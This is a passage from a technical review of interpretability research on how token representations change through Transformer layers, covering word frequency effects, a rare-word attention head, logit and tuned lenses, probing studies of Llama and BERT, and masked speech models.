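| Change | Frequent tokens change more at every layer | Frequent tokens change more, but the gap closes towards the top | Rare tokens change more in the upper layers |
| Influence | Rare tokens have more, with an extreme effect at the first layer | Rare tokens have more, with an extreme effect at every layer | Rare tokens are not the most influential in the lower layers |

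The pattern in the translation encoder may arise because frequent tokens carry little information. A token that occurs once in every 100 carries about 6.6 bits, and one that occurs once in a million carries about 20. A word like *of* can therefore gain a lot from context, while a rare name adds a lot to the words around it. The centring step in PWCCA may also exaggerate the difference in how much frequent and rare tokens change.

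Voita and colleagues suggest that the gap between how much rare and frequent tokens change closes in the left-to-right model because the top layers concentrate on the next token, so the current token's frequency matters less. For the masked model, they suggest that the upper layers have to rebuild the token's identity from a more general representation, and that this takes larger changes for rare tokens. The centring effect cannot easily explain the masked model's result, because it would make frequent tokens appear to change more.

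Voita and colleagues found similar patterns when they grouped tokens by part of speech. Prepositions, conjunctions and other classes with many frequent words changed more and influenced other tokens less. This adds only weak evidence, because part of speech and frequency are closely linked. Comparing rare nouns with frequent nouns would show whether frequency matters within a single class.

### Training with random replacements

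Voita and colleagues suspected that the masked model relies less on rare tokens in its lower layers because some of its input tokens are masked or wrong during training, so it has to process the context before it can rely on a token. To test this, they retrained the left-to-right and translation models with 10% of the input tokens replaced by random ones. The extreme influence of rare tokens disappeared in both.

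A short calculation shows why random replacement should affect rare tokens in particular. Suppose the replacements come evenly from the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. A given token then appears as a replacement at about three in a million positions, however common it is in real text. For a frequent token, these false occurrences hardly matter. For a rare one, they can outnumber the real ones. The masked objective replaces only 1.5% of all tokens at random, so the effect there is smaller:

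| Frequency of the token in ordinary text | False occurrences with 10% replacement | False occurrences in masked training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.03% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26% | 5% |
| 1 in a million | 78% | 35% |

The experiment therefore supports the explanation but doesn't fully prove it for the masked model, because it used more than six times as many random replacements as masked training does. Masked training also replaces another 12% of tokens with the mask symbol, but the symbol marks those positions, so they shouldn't make the model rely less on ordinary rare words.

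### The attention head for rare words

In an earlier study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found a possible mechanism for the influence of rare tokens. They examined models that translated from English into Russian, German or French. In every model, one attention head (one of a layer's parallel attention computations) in the first encoder layer tended to attend to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

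In the model trained on film subtitles, this head attended most to the rarest token in 66% of cases, and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In the models trained on WMT data, it attended most to one of the two rarest in more than half of cases. These figures exclude sentences whose tokens were all among the 500 most frequent. Voita, Talbot and colleagues also estimated that this head contributed far more to the model's predictions than the others in its layer.

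The head's location fits the 2019 comparison of objectives, in which rare tokens had their extreme influence at the first layer of the translation encoder. Voita and colleagues concluded that the head is probably a product of overfitting, meaning that it helps the model fit its training data but not translate new text. Their replacement experiment does not settle this, because training with wrong tokens would teach a model to rely less on rare words even if relying on them was useful in clean text. Showing overfitting would require removing the head and checking whether translation of new text suffers.

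In the earlier study, Voita, Talbot and colleagues removed heads in a different way. They continued training a finished model with a penalty on the number of heads in use, which gradually switched off the least useful ones. When 17 of the subtitle model's 48 encoder heads remained, the rare-word head was among them. This shows that the head is useful for the training objective, but it does not rule out overfitting, because the choice of which heads to keep also depends on the training data.

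*No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) found no special attention for rare tokens near the output of GPT-2 XL and Pythia models, which are trained left-to-right. The attention patterns for rare and common tokens had a correlation of 0.89 and were about equally concentrated. Liu also switched off attention heads and measured the effect on neurons that are especially important for predicting rare tokens. In Pythia-410M, switching off the most important head reduced these neurons' activity by 7.8%, a random head by 7.1%, and all heads in a layer by 42%.

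Liu's result is compatible with the finding from translation, because Liu studied how late layers process rare tokens, while the rare-word head is in the first layer and affects how other tokens use rare ones. But the result makes it less likely that rare tokens depend on dedicated heads throughout a network. The left-to-right model in the 2019 study, where rare tokens had an extreme influence at every layer, may therefore use some other mechanism.

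### Do later measures agree?

A token's influence on another depends on both its attention weight and the size of the vector being weighted, so attention weights alone are an incomplete measure. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both together. In each head, token $j$ contributes the vector $\alpha_{i,j} f(x_j)$ to token $i$, where $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the transformed vector of token $j$. They measured the contribution by the length of this product. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.5 contributes 0.3, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 6 contributes 0.6.

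In BERT, rarer words had longer transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, while the correlation with its attention weight was 0.06. Without special symbols, full stops and commas, the figures were 0.69 and 0.28. This supports the finding that rare tokens influence others more, though the cause in BERT is mainly the length of the vectors, whereas in the rare-word head it is where the attention goes. The correlations average over the whole network, so they cannot be used to test the exception that the 2019 study found in the lower layers of its masked model.

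The evidence on change is less consistent. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, compared what a token receives from its context in an attention step with what it keeps of its own vector:

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert + \lVert \text{part from the token itself}\rVert}.$$

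The share from context averaged only 19% in BERT-base, because the residual connection carries so much of the old vector forward. This share was higher for frequent words, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between it and frequency rank. The relation was stronger in BERT-large but absent or reversed in four smaller versions. The masked model of 2019 had six layers, half as many as BERT-base, so its unusual behaviour may be partly due to its size.

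In BERT-base, the share from context also tended to fall from the lower to the upper layers. If the 2019 masked model behaves the same way, the large changes in its upper layers could come from the feed-forward step rather than from tokens taking in more context. This analysis leaves out the feed-forward step, which can change a vector without new information from other tokens.

Measures of how tokens influence one another can mislead if they leave out the feed-forward step. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* compared several measures on sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another. In *the pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne*, for example, *do* was masked, and its form depends on *pictures*. BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases, so it must have used the decisive word. Raw attention weights identified that word less well than random scores did, and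 the 2021 measure of Kobayashi and colleagues also failed to show that the model used it. Value Zeroing, which includes the feed-forward step, did best across the layers. The 2019 influence measure likewise removes a token and uses the output of the whole layer. The comparison therefore supports the general approach, but it did not examine word frequency.

Attention rollout, the best-known method for tracing influence across several layers, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. It assumes that a token's own vector and the attention output contribute equally at each layer. If these shares multiplied over BERT's 12 layers, only 0.02% of a token's final vector would come directly from its own starting vector. If context instead contributed 19% at each layer, which is the measured average, the token's own share would be about 8%. Rollout can therefore greatly overstate how much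 tokens mix.

Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, report that rare words cause larger shifts in BERT. They replaced a word with the vocabulary item whose starting vector was most similar and measured the shift in the starting vectors, before any attention was applied. A larger shift for rare words therefore means that their closest substitutes are further away, which is little evidence of how rare words affect other tokens.

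In large left-to-right models, influence is harder to measure because of attention sinks, tokens that absorb a large share of the attention weight and often sit at the edge of the text. BERT's separator symbol, which marks the end of a passage, behaves similarly. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) found that it receives large weights but passes on short vectors, so it contributes little. They found the same pattern for full stops and commas.

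If a sink has 80% of the attention weight, blocking it multiplies the weight of every other token by five. The vectors can then change greatly even though the sink contributed almost nothing to them. The 2019 method would therefore overstate the influence of sinks. Since sinks are mostly frequent tokens, they cannot explain why rare tokens scored higher. In a large left-to-right model, however, the same method might rank a sink above every rare word, so Value Zeroing would be the safer choice.

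## Left-to-right models: losing the current word and forming the next

In the left-to-right model of Voita and colleagues, the estimated mutual information between a token and its own vector falls steadily from the bottom layer to the top, while the vector's mutual information with the next token rises. The fall means that the current token becomes harder to read from the vector, but it does not mean that the network has deleted the token.

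### What changes around a word

Some MI with the next token comes from the current token alone. *The* often follows *of*, for instance, so a vector that contained nothing but *of* would already be informative about the next word. The nearest-neighbour tests exclude this effect because they compare only occurrences of the same word. In the left-to-right model, they gave these results:

| Property of the occurrence | Importance from bottom to top |
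|---|---|
| Word on its left | Falls |
| Word on its right | Rises |
| Position in the sentence | Falls |
| Left part of the CCG supertag | Rises, then falls |
| Right part of the CCG supertag | Rises |

The left-to-right model computes each vector without access to the next word, so it can group occurrences only by its prediction of that word, which limits the score. Suppose *is* follows *it* in 50% of cases, *was* in 30% and *has* in 20%, and the context gives no further clue. Two occurrences of *it* then share the next word with a probability of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%, however good the model is. The previous word is in the input, so the score for that word could reach 100%. The directions of the two curves are therefore easier to compare than their heights.

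The supertag results show an intermediate step. For *ate* in *my dog ate the cake*, the left-to-right model first builds up information about the left part of the tag, which it can infer from *my dog ate*. In higher layers this information fades, while information about the right part grows. Once the model has a subject and a verb, it can predict an object such as *the cake*, and it then needs less of the detail behind that prediction.

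Voita and colleagues also plotted occurrences of *is*, *are*, *was* and *were* in two dimensions. In the left-to-right model, the points for the four words mix more in higher layers. This is plausible for next-token prediction, because *my dog is* and *my dog was* share many continuations.

### Why next-token prediction would have this effect

Voita and colleagues explain the curves with the information bottleneck: training favours dropping what does not help to predict the next token. The way the model produces its prediction gives a more specific reason. It multiplies the top vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each vocabulary item, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. If the top vector is the sum of a useful part $h_{\text{new}}$ and a leftover part $h_{\text{old}}$, the scores are

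$$W_U(h_{\text{new}} + h_{\text{old}}) = W_U h_{\text{new}} + W_U h_{\text{old}}.$$

The matrix has about 32,000 rows and only 512 columns, so it normally maps no nonzero leftover vector to zero. Leftover content therefore changes the prediction unless it raises all scores equally. Training can make this content so small that it hardly affects the scores, but it can still distinguish one input from another, which is consistent with the theorem that different prompts keep different vectors.

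The explanation is easier to test on board games than on language, where it is rarely clear which details of a text matter for the next word. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained a Transformer on random games of Othello, written as sequences of moves. At any point in a game, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes decoded these squares more accurately than the others, and the gap grew with depth, though the others could still be decoded above chance.

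The Othello result supports the claim that the next-token objective determines which information fades. But one-directional attention also shapes the 2019 curve, because it prevents later layers from recovering a lost token from other positions.

### Gradual fading and sudden erasure in Llama models

The same pattern appears in much larger networks. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b, a left-to-right model with 32 layers. Each probe used one token's vector to predict that token, the next token, or the token one, two or three places earlier. They trained a separate probe for each layer and relative position, using 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text.

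On 273,000 unseen tokens from the same collection, the probes gradually became worse through the layers at identifying the current and previous tokens, and better at predicting the next one. This matches the 2019 curves, although the model is about a thousand times the size of a small research network and the probes learn from labels instead of relying on clusters.

Names behaved differently in tests by Feucht and colleagues, who used 5,063 prompts that require a fact about a named subject and that Llama-2-7b completes correctly. At the last token of the name, the current and preceding tokens became hard for probes to recover within the early layers. At *Wars* in *Star Wars*, for example, the probes soon failed to recover either *Star* or *Wars*. The same rapid loss occurred at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles. Llama-3-8b also showed this loss for both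 names and words.

Feucht and colleagues suggest that the early layers combine the tokens of a word or name into a representation of the whole. Llama-2-7b splits *northeastern* into *n*, *ort*, *he* and *astern*. None of these pieces has much to do with the word's meaning, and *astern* on its own means behind a ship. Once the model has a representation of *northeastern*, the pieces are of little use for predicting what comes next. In this account, the model has an implicit vocabulary of words, names and phrases in addition to its list of tokens.

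Two checks make it less likely that the effect comes from the probes. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, where the probes should also fail if they were bad at tokens that occur in names. For single-token names, the previous token remained readable at rates near 100%. The sequences in the names were also about as common in the probes' training data as other sequences, and the effect remained without the few common exceptions.

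The evidence for an implicit vocabulary is weaker. Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence of tokens by how much the probes' confidence in its tokens fell between layers 1 and 9, then used the scores to divide texts into units. On the 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. About 45% were multi-token words or names, but the method recovered under 2% of all such words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or names, though some others were recognisable phrases such as *gold medalists*. Early erasure is common on average at the ends of words and names, but it does not reliably identify individual ones.

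This effect would not have appeared in the 2019 study's MI estimates, because they cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, which are mostly whole words. The study's gradual curve is therefore best compared with the results on ordinary text.

### Why another probe finds a dip in the middle

In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) found a different curve in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, some further trained to follow instructions, and in two embedding models, which produce vectors for comparing whole texts. Token identity was easy to read in the earliest layers and hardest to read in roughly the middle half of the network. It became somewhat easier to read in later layers, then harder again near the output.

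Their probe has to translate a layer's vector back into the model's own table of starting vectors. It first computes

$$z = W h + b,$$

where $h$ is the token's vector and the probe learns $W$ and $b$ separately for each layer. It then compares the direction of $z$ with the starting vector $e_v$ of every vocabulary item $v$ and scores each item by the cosine between them. The item with the highest score is the probe's answer. Rizwan and colleagues trained the probes on passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia, typically up to 3,000 passages.

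Feucht and colleagues used a more flexible probe, which learns separate weights for every vocabulary item and does not use the starting vectors. Llama-2-7b has vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each probe has about 131 million weights. A probe that uses the starting vectors would have about 17 million for the same model.

A small hypothetical case shows why the results can differ:

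| Word | Starting vector | Vector in a middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| *dog* | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| *cat* | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| *eat* | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| *sing* | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The four middle-layer vectors point in four different directions, so a probe with separate weights for each word can identify all of them, but the probe of Rizwan and colleagues cannot. In the middle layer, the point halfway between *dog* and *cat* is the same as the point halfway between *eat* and *sing*. Computing $z$ preserves halfway points, so the two pairs still share one afterward. Identifying all four words would require the sum of that point's two coordinates to be positive for *dog* and *cat* but negative for *eat* and *sing*.

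Both studies can therefore be right. The current token may become gradually harder for any linear method to identify, while the arrangement of the words moves away from the starting table in the middle layers and then partly back towards it. The late recovery suggests this, because later layers of a left-to-right model can hardly regain the current token from other positions. Much of what the probe recovers late must therefore already have been in the vector at mid-depth, in a form the probe could not use. This argument does not apply to one of the embedding models, which attends in both directions.

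Another test by Rizwan and colleagues also suggests that the middle layers still contain the wording. They took a sentence such as *Justin Fleming was originally from*, a paraphrase (*Justin Fleming was native to*) and a sentence with similar words but another person (*Andrew Durante is originally from*). They checked whether the first two were closer to each other than either was to the third. Failures caused by shared words were most frequent at about the depth where the probe identified tokens least accurately.

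The two studies also used different models and texts, which may explain part of the contrast. Applying both probes to the same vectors would show how much of it comes from the probes. In both studies, token identity is harder to read near the output than at the start, as in the 2019 results.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Probes for the next token need training data, but a left-to-right model already contains a tool for turning vectors into predictions. At the top layer $L$, it rescales the vector, multiplies it by the output matrix and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same steps to a vector from a lower layer $l$:

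$$p_l = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^l)\right).$$

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, which applies it to a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The first layers gave nonsense or simple guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was often among the top candidates. After the text *We train GPT-3, an aut*, an early guess was *oreceptor*, which would make *autoreceptor*. Later layers replaced it with *oregressive*.

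The input token almost never ranked first in the early layers, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for starting vectors and for output. According to the post, the more layers keep the vector similar to the current token, the fewer remain to turn it into the next one. The input token still often ranked in the hundreds or thousands in a vocabulary of about 50,000, far higher than an arbitrary token would.

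In other models, the logit lens gives the opposite impression. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. They attribute the method's failures partly to representational drift: layers can store the same information in different directions. Suppose a middle layer represents the prediction *is* with a large second coordinate, but the output matrix reads *is* from the first. The logit lens then misses the prediction, even though swapping the coordinates would reveal it.

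The tuned lens learns such a translation for each layer. Belrose and colleagues first transform the vector to $A_l h^l + b_l$ and then apply the logit lens. They choose $A_l$ and $b_l$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_L \,\Vert\, p_l\right)\right],$$

where $p_L$ is the model's final distribution and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the early distribution is from it. The model itself stays unchanged. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens, and its predictions improved fairly smoothly with depth. It also removed most of a bias towards certain words. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution from the logit lens differed from the final one by 4 to 5 bits at most layers.

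Training the lens on the final distribution has a drawback. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the tuned lens is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, and may hide intermediate steps. For example, if a middle layer represents only *capital of France*, the learned translation might already give *Paris*. This would show that the answer is linearly predictable at that layer, but not that the model has already produced it.

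### When the next token appears

How early the next token appears depends on which lens a researcher uses. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained tuned lenses for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the first layer, the final token was already the learned lens's top choice at about 20% to 33% of positions, while the logit lens found almost nothing until late in the network. They divide the layers into three phases:

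| Phase | Average share of the layers | Final token ranked first by the learned lens | Final token ranked first by the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates appear | 20% | Rises to about 35% | About 1% |
| One candidate gains on the others | 59% | Rises to about 56% | 3% to 10% |
| The model writes its choice for output | 21% | Rises further | 30% to 50% |

In the last phase, the additions to the vector become up to ten times larger and concentrate on fewer directions, which align the choice with the output matrix. In deeper models, most of the extra layers belong to the middle phase. This would explain why a free probe shows information about the next token rising gradually, whereas the logit lens shows a late jump.

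The number of phases is less certain than the trend. Lombardo and colleagues measured how similar the most important directions of the learned lens are from one layer to the next. This similarity rises, levels off and falls. Their procedure places one boundary in each half of the curve, so it always produces three phases, even if the underlying change is gradual. The share of correct top choices does rise smoothly across the boundaries.

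A model can also predict the correct token at the first layer without understanding much of the context. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, applied tuned lenses to four models. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top choices at the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. About 80% of these early choices changed by the last layer. The ten most frequent tokens make up roughly a quarter of the text, so a model that guessed them without using any context would often be right.

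These early guesses may come partly from the lens. The lens is trained to match the model's final distribution, and predicting frequent tokens is a good way to do that when a vector carries little information. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested the order of processing without a lens. While a model answered a multiple-choice question, they replaced its vector at one layer with the vector from a task that involved classifying a text as positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they replaced the vector in an early layer, but answered *positive* or *negative* when they replaced it in a late layer. So the model settles the range of suitable answers only after the early layers.

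The depth required also varies by token. Gupta and colleagues found that articles, prepositions and punctuation reached the top ranks in earlier layers than nouns, verbs and adjectives. In answers of several tokens, such as *New York City*, the first token took the most layers. The smooth 2019 curve averages over these differences, and its 1,000 frequent tokens include many that need few layers.

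### What a vector keeps for later tokens

A token's vector also has to supply information to later tokens. *interpreting GPT* gives an example in which the model has to copy the word *plasma* from an earlier sentence. *Plasma* remained unusually prominent in its own vector through the layers at its first occurrence, but ranked first only in the last layers at the position where the model had to repeat it. The post suggests that early layers preserve rare tokens for copying, but notes that other unusual tokens were not preserved as well.

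Rofin and colleagues distinguish three ways in which training can give a vector a certain feature:

- **Direct learning:** the feature helps to predict the next token.
- **Pre-caching:** the feature helps later tokens, which read it through attention.
- **Circuit sharing:** the feature is useful at other positions, and because all positions use the same weights, the model computes it here too.

Because of circuit sharing, a vector can contain information that is not needed for its own prediction or any later one. The presence of a feature therefore does not by itself show that the model is preparing for later tokens.

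Rofin and colleagues measured the value of pre-caching by training tiny models on children's stories, some in the ordinary way and some with the "myopic" method of Wu and colleagues, which stops later errors from shaping earlier vectors. The prediction error was 3.29 for the myopic models and 2.53 for the ordinary ones, so the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was less than half as high for the myopic models. Wu and colleagues had found a gap in error of only 0.12 with the small GPT-2 architecture, which corresponds to a probability about 11% lower. The larger gap in tiny models does not fit a simple rule that pre-caching matters only at scale. However, the two studies also used different training texts, and no experiment has yet separated the effects of text and model size.

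Probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, so this grammatical information did not depend on pre-caching. This fits the idea that the 2019 left-to-right model builds up the left part of a supertag because that part helps predict the next token.

A vector can also contain a forecast of tokens beyond the next one. In English, such a forecast helps a model choose between *a* and *an*, because the choice depends on the word that follows. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) reports that in late layers, a probe at the position before the article included the word after the article among its top five candidates in up to about 90% of cases. The probe did much worse on randomly chosen tokens.

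Predictions of later tokens are usually accurate only over a short range. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested predictions up to eight tokens ahead while models wrote out their reasoning, and found that accuracy fell with distance. Longer-range predictions worked only for tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used a measure based on mutual information and also found a short range on text generated from a grammar. On path-finding problems, however, the computation before the first output token remained informative about later steps.

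Such forecasts may work even if the model computes nothing specifically for later tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, Rofin and colleagues estimated how much each feature affects the next prediction and how much it affects later ones. The features with the most effect on later predictions contributed less than others to linear forecasts of upcoming tokens. The forecasts therefore seem to rely largely on features that also help predict the next token. For instance, a feature indicating that the text is a recipe would help predict both the next word and several after it.

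The vectors may carry more information overall even as they lose information about the current token. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information they carry at each layer of Llama 3.2-1B. Cho and colleagues trained a small network to compress vectors from 262,144 texts into binary strings, and used the entropy of these strings as the estimate. The estimate rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off later. Cho and colleagues conclude that deeper layers take in more context. However, the estimate does not separate information about words already read from predictions of words to come, so part of the increase may reflect those predictions.

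## Masked models: losing the word and rebuilding it

In the 2019 masked model, the estimated mutual information (MI) between a token and its vector falls, then recovers in the top two of the six layers. Voita and colleagues found this on text with no masked or replaced tokens, and their nearest-neighbour test for token identity gave a very similar curve. The left-to-right model and the translation encoder showed no recovery.

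On intact text, the input word is also the word the model should predict, so the curve can't show where the recovered information comes from. Voita and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement at positions where a random word had replaced the original. If *apple* replaces *dog* in *my dog is hairy*, the model should predict *dog* from the vector at *apple*. Towards the top layers, MI with the random input words fell and MI with the correct words rose. The input at that position doesn't identify *dog*, so the information must come from the rest of the sentence.

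The nearest-neighbour tests on occurrences of a single word gave these results for the masked model:

| Property of the occurrence | Importance from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| Words on its left and right | Rises until layer 2, then falls |
| CCG supertag | Falls in the higher layers |
| Position in the sentence | Falls |

For the plot of *is*, *are*, *was* and *were*, Voita and colleagues masked 15% of the masked model's input tokens, as in training. In the first layer, the masked occurrences formed their own cluster. In higher layers, they joined the unmasked occurrences of the same words, and the four words became easier to tell apart. In the translation encoder and the left-to-right model, the four words mixed more in higher layers.

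Voita and colleagues divide the process into two phases. During context encoding, a vector takes in information about the surrounding text and becomes less specific to its own word. During token reconstruction, the top layers turn this representation back into a particular word. Rare tokens change more than frequent ones in the upper layers, which fits this account.

The boundary between the phases is not sharp. The importance of adjacent words declines after layer 2, but token identity recovers only in layers 5 and 6, possibly because the test counts only exact matches. If the vector at *dog* still records that a possessive comes before it, but no longer that the possessive is *my*, then the vectors for *dog* after *my* and after *your* will lie close together. The score for adjacent words then falls, even though the vector still contains information about the context.

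### Why training rewards rebuilding a visible word

The masking procedure explains why the top layer should identify even a word that was visible in the input. Of the positions that count towards the error, 10% keep their original word and 10% receive a random one, so when the model has to make a prediction at a visible word, that word is wrong about half the time.

Let $p(w \mid c)$ be the probability of the visible word $w$ given the rest of the sentence, and let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary. If random replacements come evenly from the vocabulary, Bayes' rule gives the probability that training left the word unchanged:

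$$P(\text{unchanged} \mid w, c) = \frac{0.1\,p(w \mid c)}{0.1\,p(w \mid c) + 0.1/V} = \frac{p(w \mid c)}{p(w \mid c) + 1/V}.$$

For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this gives:

| Probability of the visible word given its context | Probability that it is the original |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 32,000 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 3% |

The best prediction at a plausible word is therefore almost always the word itself, while at a very implausible one it depends mainly on the context. Most visible words do not count towards the error, but nothing in the input marks the ones that do, so the model has to make the same kind of prediction at all of them, including in intact text.

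This explains why token identity should be easy to read at the top, but not why it becomes harder to read in the middle. On intact text, the input word is by far the best clue to the output, so the information bottleneck gives no reason to drop it. A network could keep the word throughout and, near the top, compare it with the context.

Two other features of training may cause the dip. First, a token's vector also has to help build the vectors of other tokens, which may require only the information that *dog* is a singular noun. Second, 80% of the positions scored in the training loss contain the mask symbol, and the network uses the same weights at every position, so the layers that learn to predict a word from context alone also process visible words. The 2019 experiments do not test either explanation.

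They also do not establish how much information about the word the vectors lose, because a clustering estimate can fall while the word remains recoverable. On intact text, the top layers may therefore only make existing information easier to detect. This cannot explain the result at replaced positions, because the correct word was never there.

### How much of a word BERT keeps

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested how well BERT's vectors identify the tokens they started from. They ran 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens each, through the 12-layer BERT-base. For each layer, they trained a function that maps a token's vector back towards its starting vector. They then checked whether the function's output was closer to that token's starting vector than to any other in the same example.

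With a learned linear map, the test still identified 93% of tokens at the last layer. The rate declined gradually with depth and did not recover at the top. Without the map, vectors stayed close to their starting vectors up to layer 4. The identification rate then fell steadily.

Brunner and colleagues therefore agree with the 2019 study that a token becomes harder to identify as context accumulates, but they found no dip followed by a recovery. The difference may lie partly in the tests:

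- **Alternatives:** Brunner and colleagues' test has to pick out a token only from those in the same example. The clustering estimate has to separate 1,000 frequent words, and the 2019 nearest-neighbour test uses words chosen because they are easy to confuse.
- **Position:** The starting vectors in the BERT test include position, so a map could find the right token partly by its place in the text. Brunner and colleagues cite other work showing that BERT discards much of this information after layer 3, which limits the advantage.
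- **Coordinates:** A top layer can make a word easy to identify without moving its vector back towards the starting vector. The test without a learned map would miss such a recovery.

The models differ too. BERT-base has twice as many layers as the 2019 model, and its training also included judging whether one passage follows another. Applying a linear probe and the clustering estimate to the same masked model would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurements.

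Brunner and colleagues also tested the map learned at one layer on the other layers. The map learned at layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. The map learned at layer 12 worked better the further down they applied it. The directions that identify a word at the top therefore also identify it lower down, which suggests that BERT preserves much of the word instead of rebuilding it from nothing. But the map learned at layer 11 did much worse at layer 12, so the last layer does rearrange the vectors. Brunner and colleagues attribute this to BERT's training on pairs of passages, though preparing the vectors for word prediction could have a similar effect.

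A separate measurement traced where the content of a vector comes from. Brunner and colleagues calculated how strongly a small change to each starting vector would affect a token's vector at a higher layer. The contribution of token $j$ to the vector of token $i$ at layer $l$ is

$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial h_i^l / \partial h_j^0 \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial h_i^l / \partial h_k^0 \rVert},$$

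where $h_j^0$ is the starting vector of token $j$. The median contribution of a token to its own vector was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In a text of 58 tokens, an equal share would be 1.7%, so the token itself still counted for far more than an average neighbour. But at 30% of positions in the last two layers, some other token contributed more.

Token identity can recover despite this steady fall, because the measure shows which input a vector depends on, while MI shows which word it identifies. If the top layers use *my*, *is* and *hairy* to help rebuild *dog*, the vector will identify *dog* more clearly while depending less on the original *dog*.

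### Where grammatical information appears in BERT

Voita and colleagues compare the late decline in CCG information with a result from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT for eight kinds of label, including parts of speech, phrase types, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). The probes relied on the lowest layers for parts of speech, and on successively higher layers for phrases and grammatical relations, then semantic roles, then coreference.

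The order held on average but not for every sentence. In *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, the probes on lower layers labelled *toronto* as a place. Once the probes had identified it as the object of *smoked*, its label changed from place to organisation, here a sports team. This distinction is not available from the starting vector, so the example shows what context can add to a word's representation.

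Tenney and colleagues used two measures of where a layer matters. The first let a probe combine all layers and recorded the weight it learned for each. The second gave a probe access to one more layer at a time and recorded the improvement:

$$\Delta^{(l)} = \text{Score}(P^{(l)}) - \text{Score}(P^{(l-1)}),$$

where the probe $P^{(l)}$ uses layers 0 to $l$. In the 24-layer BERT-large, the improvements for many tasks were greatest in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that simple statistical clues already settle many examples in the lower layers, while harder ones need more processing.

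Both measures tend to decline near the top, which is consistent with the 2019 result for CCG tags. This decline does not show that the top layers have lost grammatical information, because a layer that preserved everything from the layer below and added nothing would have an improvement of zero. In some cases the score dropped in the last one or two layers, but Tenney and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the probe still had access to all lower layers. None of their labels identify the word a vector stands for, so the study cannot test whether token identity is recovered.

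### Masked speech models

Developers have trained masked speech models with several targets, which makes them useful for testing whether the target shapes the top layers. In wav2vec 2.0, the first layers convert the sound wave into a sequence of vectors called local features, each covering a fraction of a second. Transformer layers then process these vectors. During training, the model has to pick out the true content of a hidden segment from wrong alternatives.

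In *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) compared each Transformer layer of wav2vec 2.0 with the local features. They used PWCCA, which is not symmetric, and averaged the results from both directions. With no input masked, the vectors became less similar to the local features through the earlier layers, then more similar again in the later ones. They compare this to the fall and recovery in the 2019 masked model.

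They also clustered the vectors with k-means to estimate their mutual information with phones (individual speech sounds) and words. In the 12-layer model, information about phones peaked at layers 6 and 7, and information about words followed a similar curve. In a 24-layer model trained on 60,000 hours of speech, word identity was easiest to read from layers 12 to 18.

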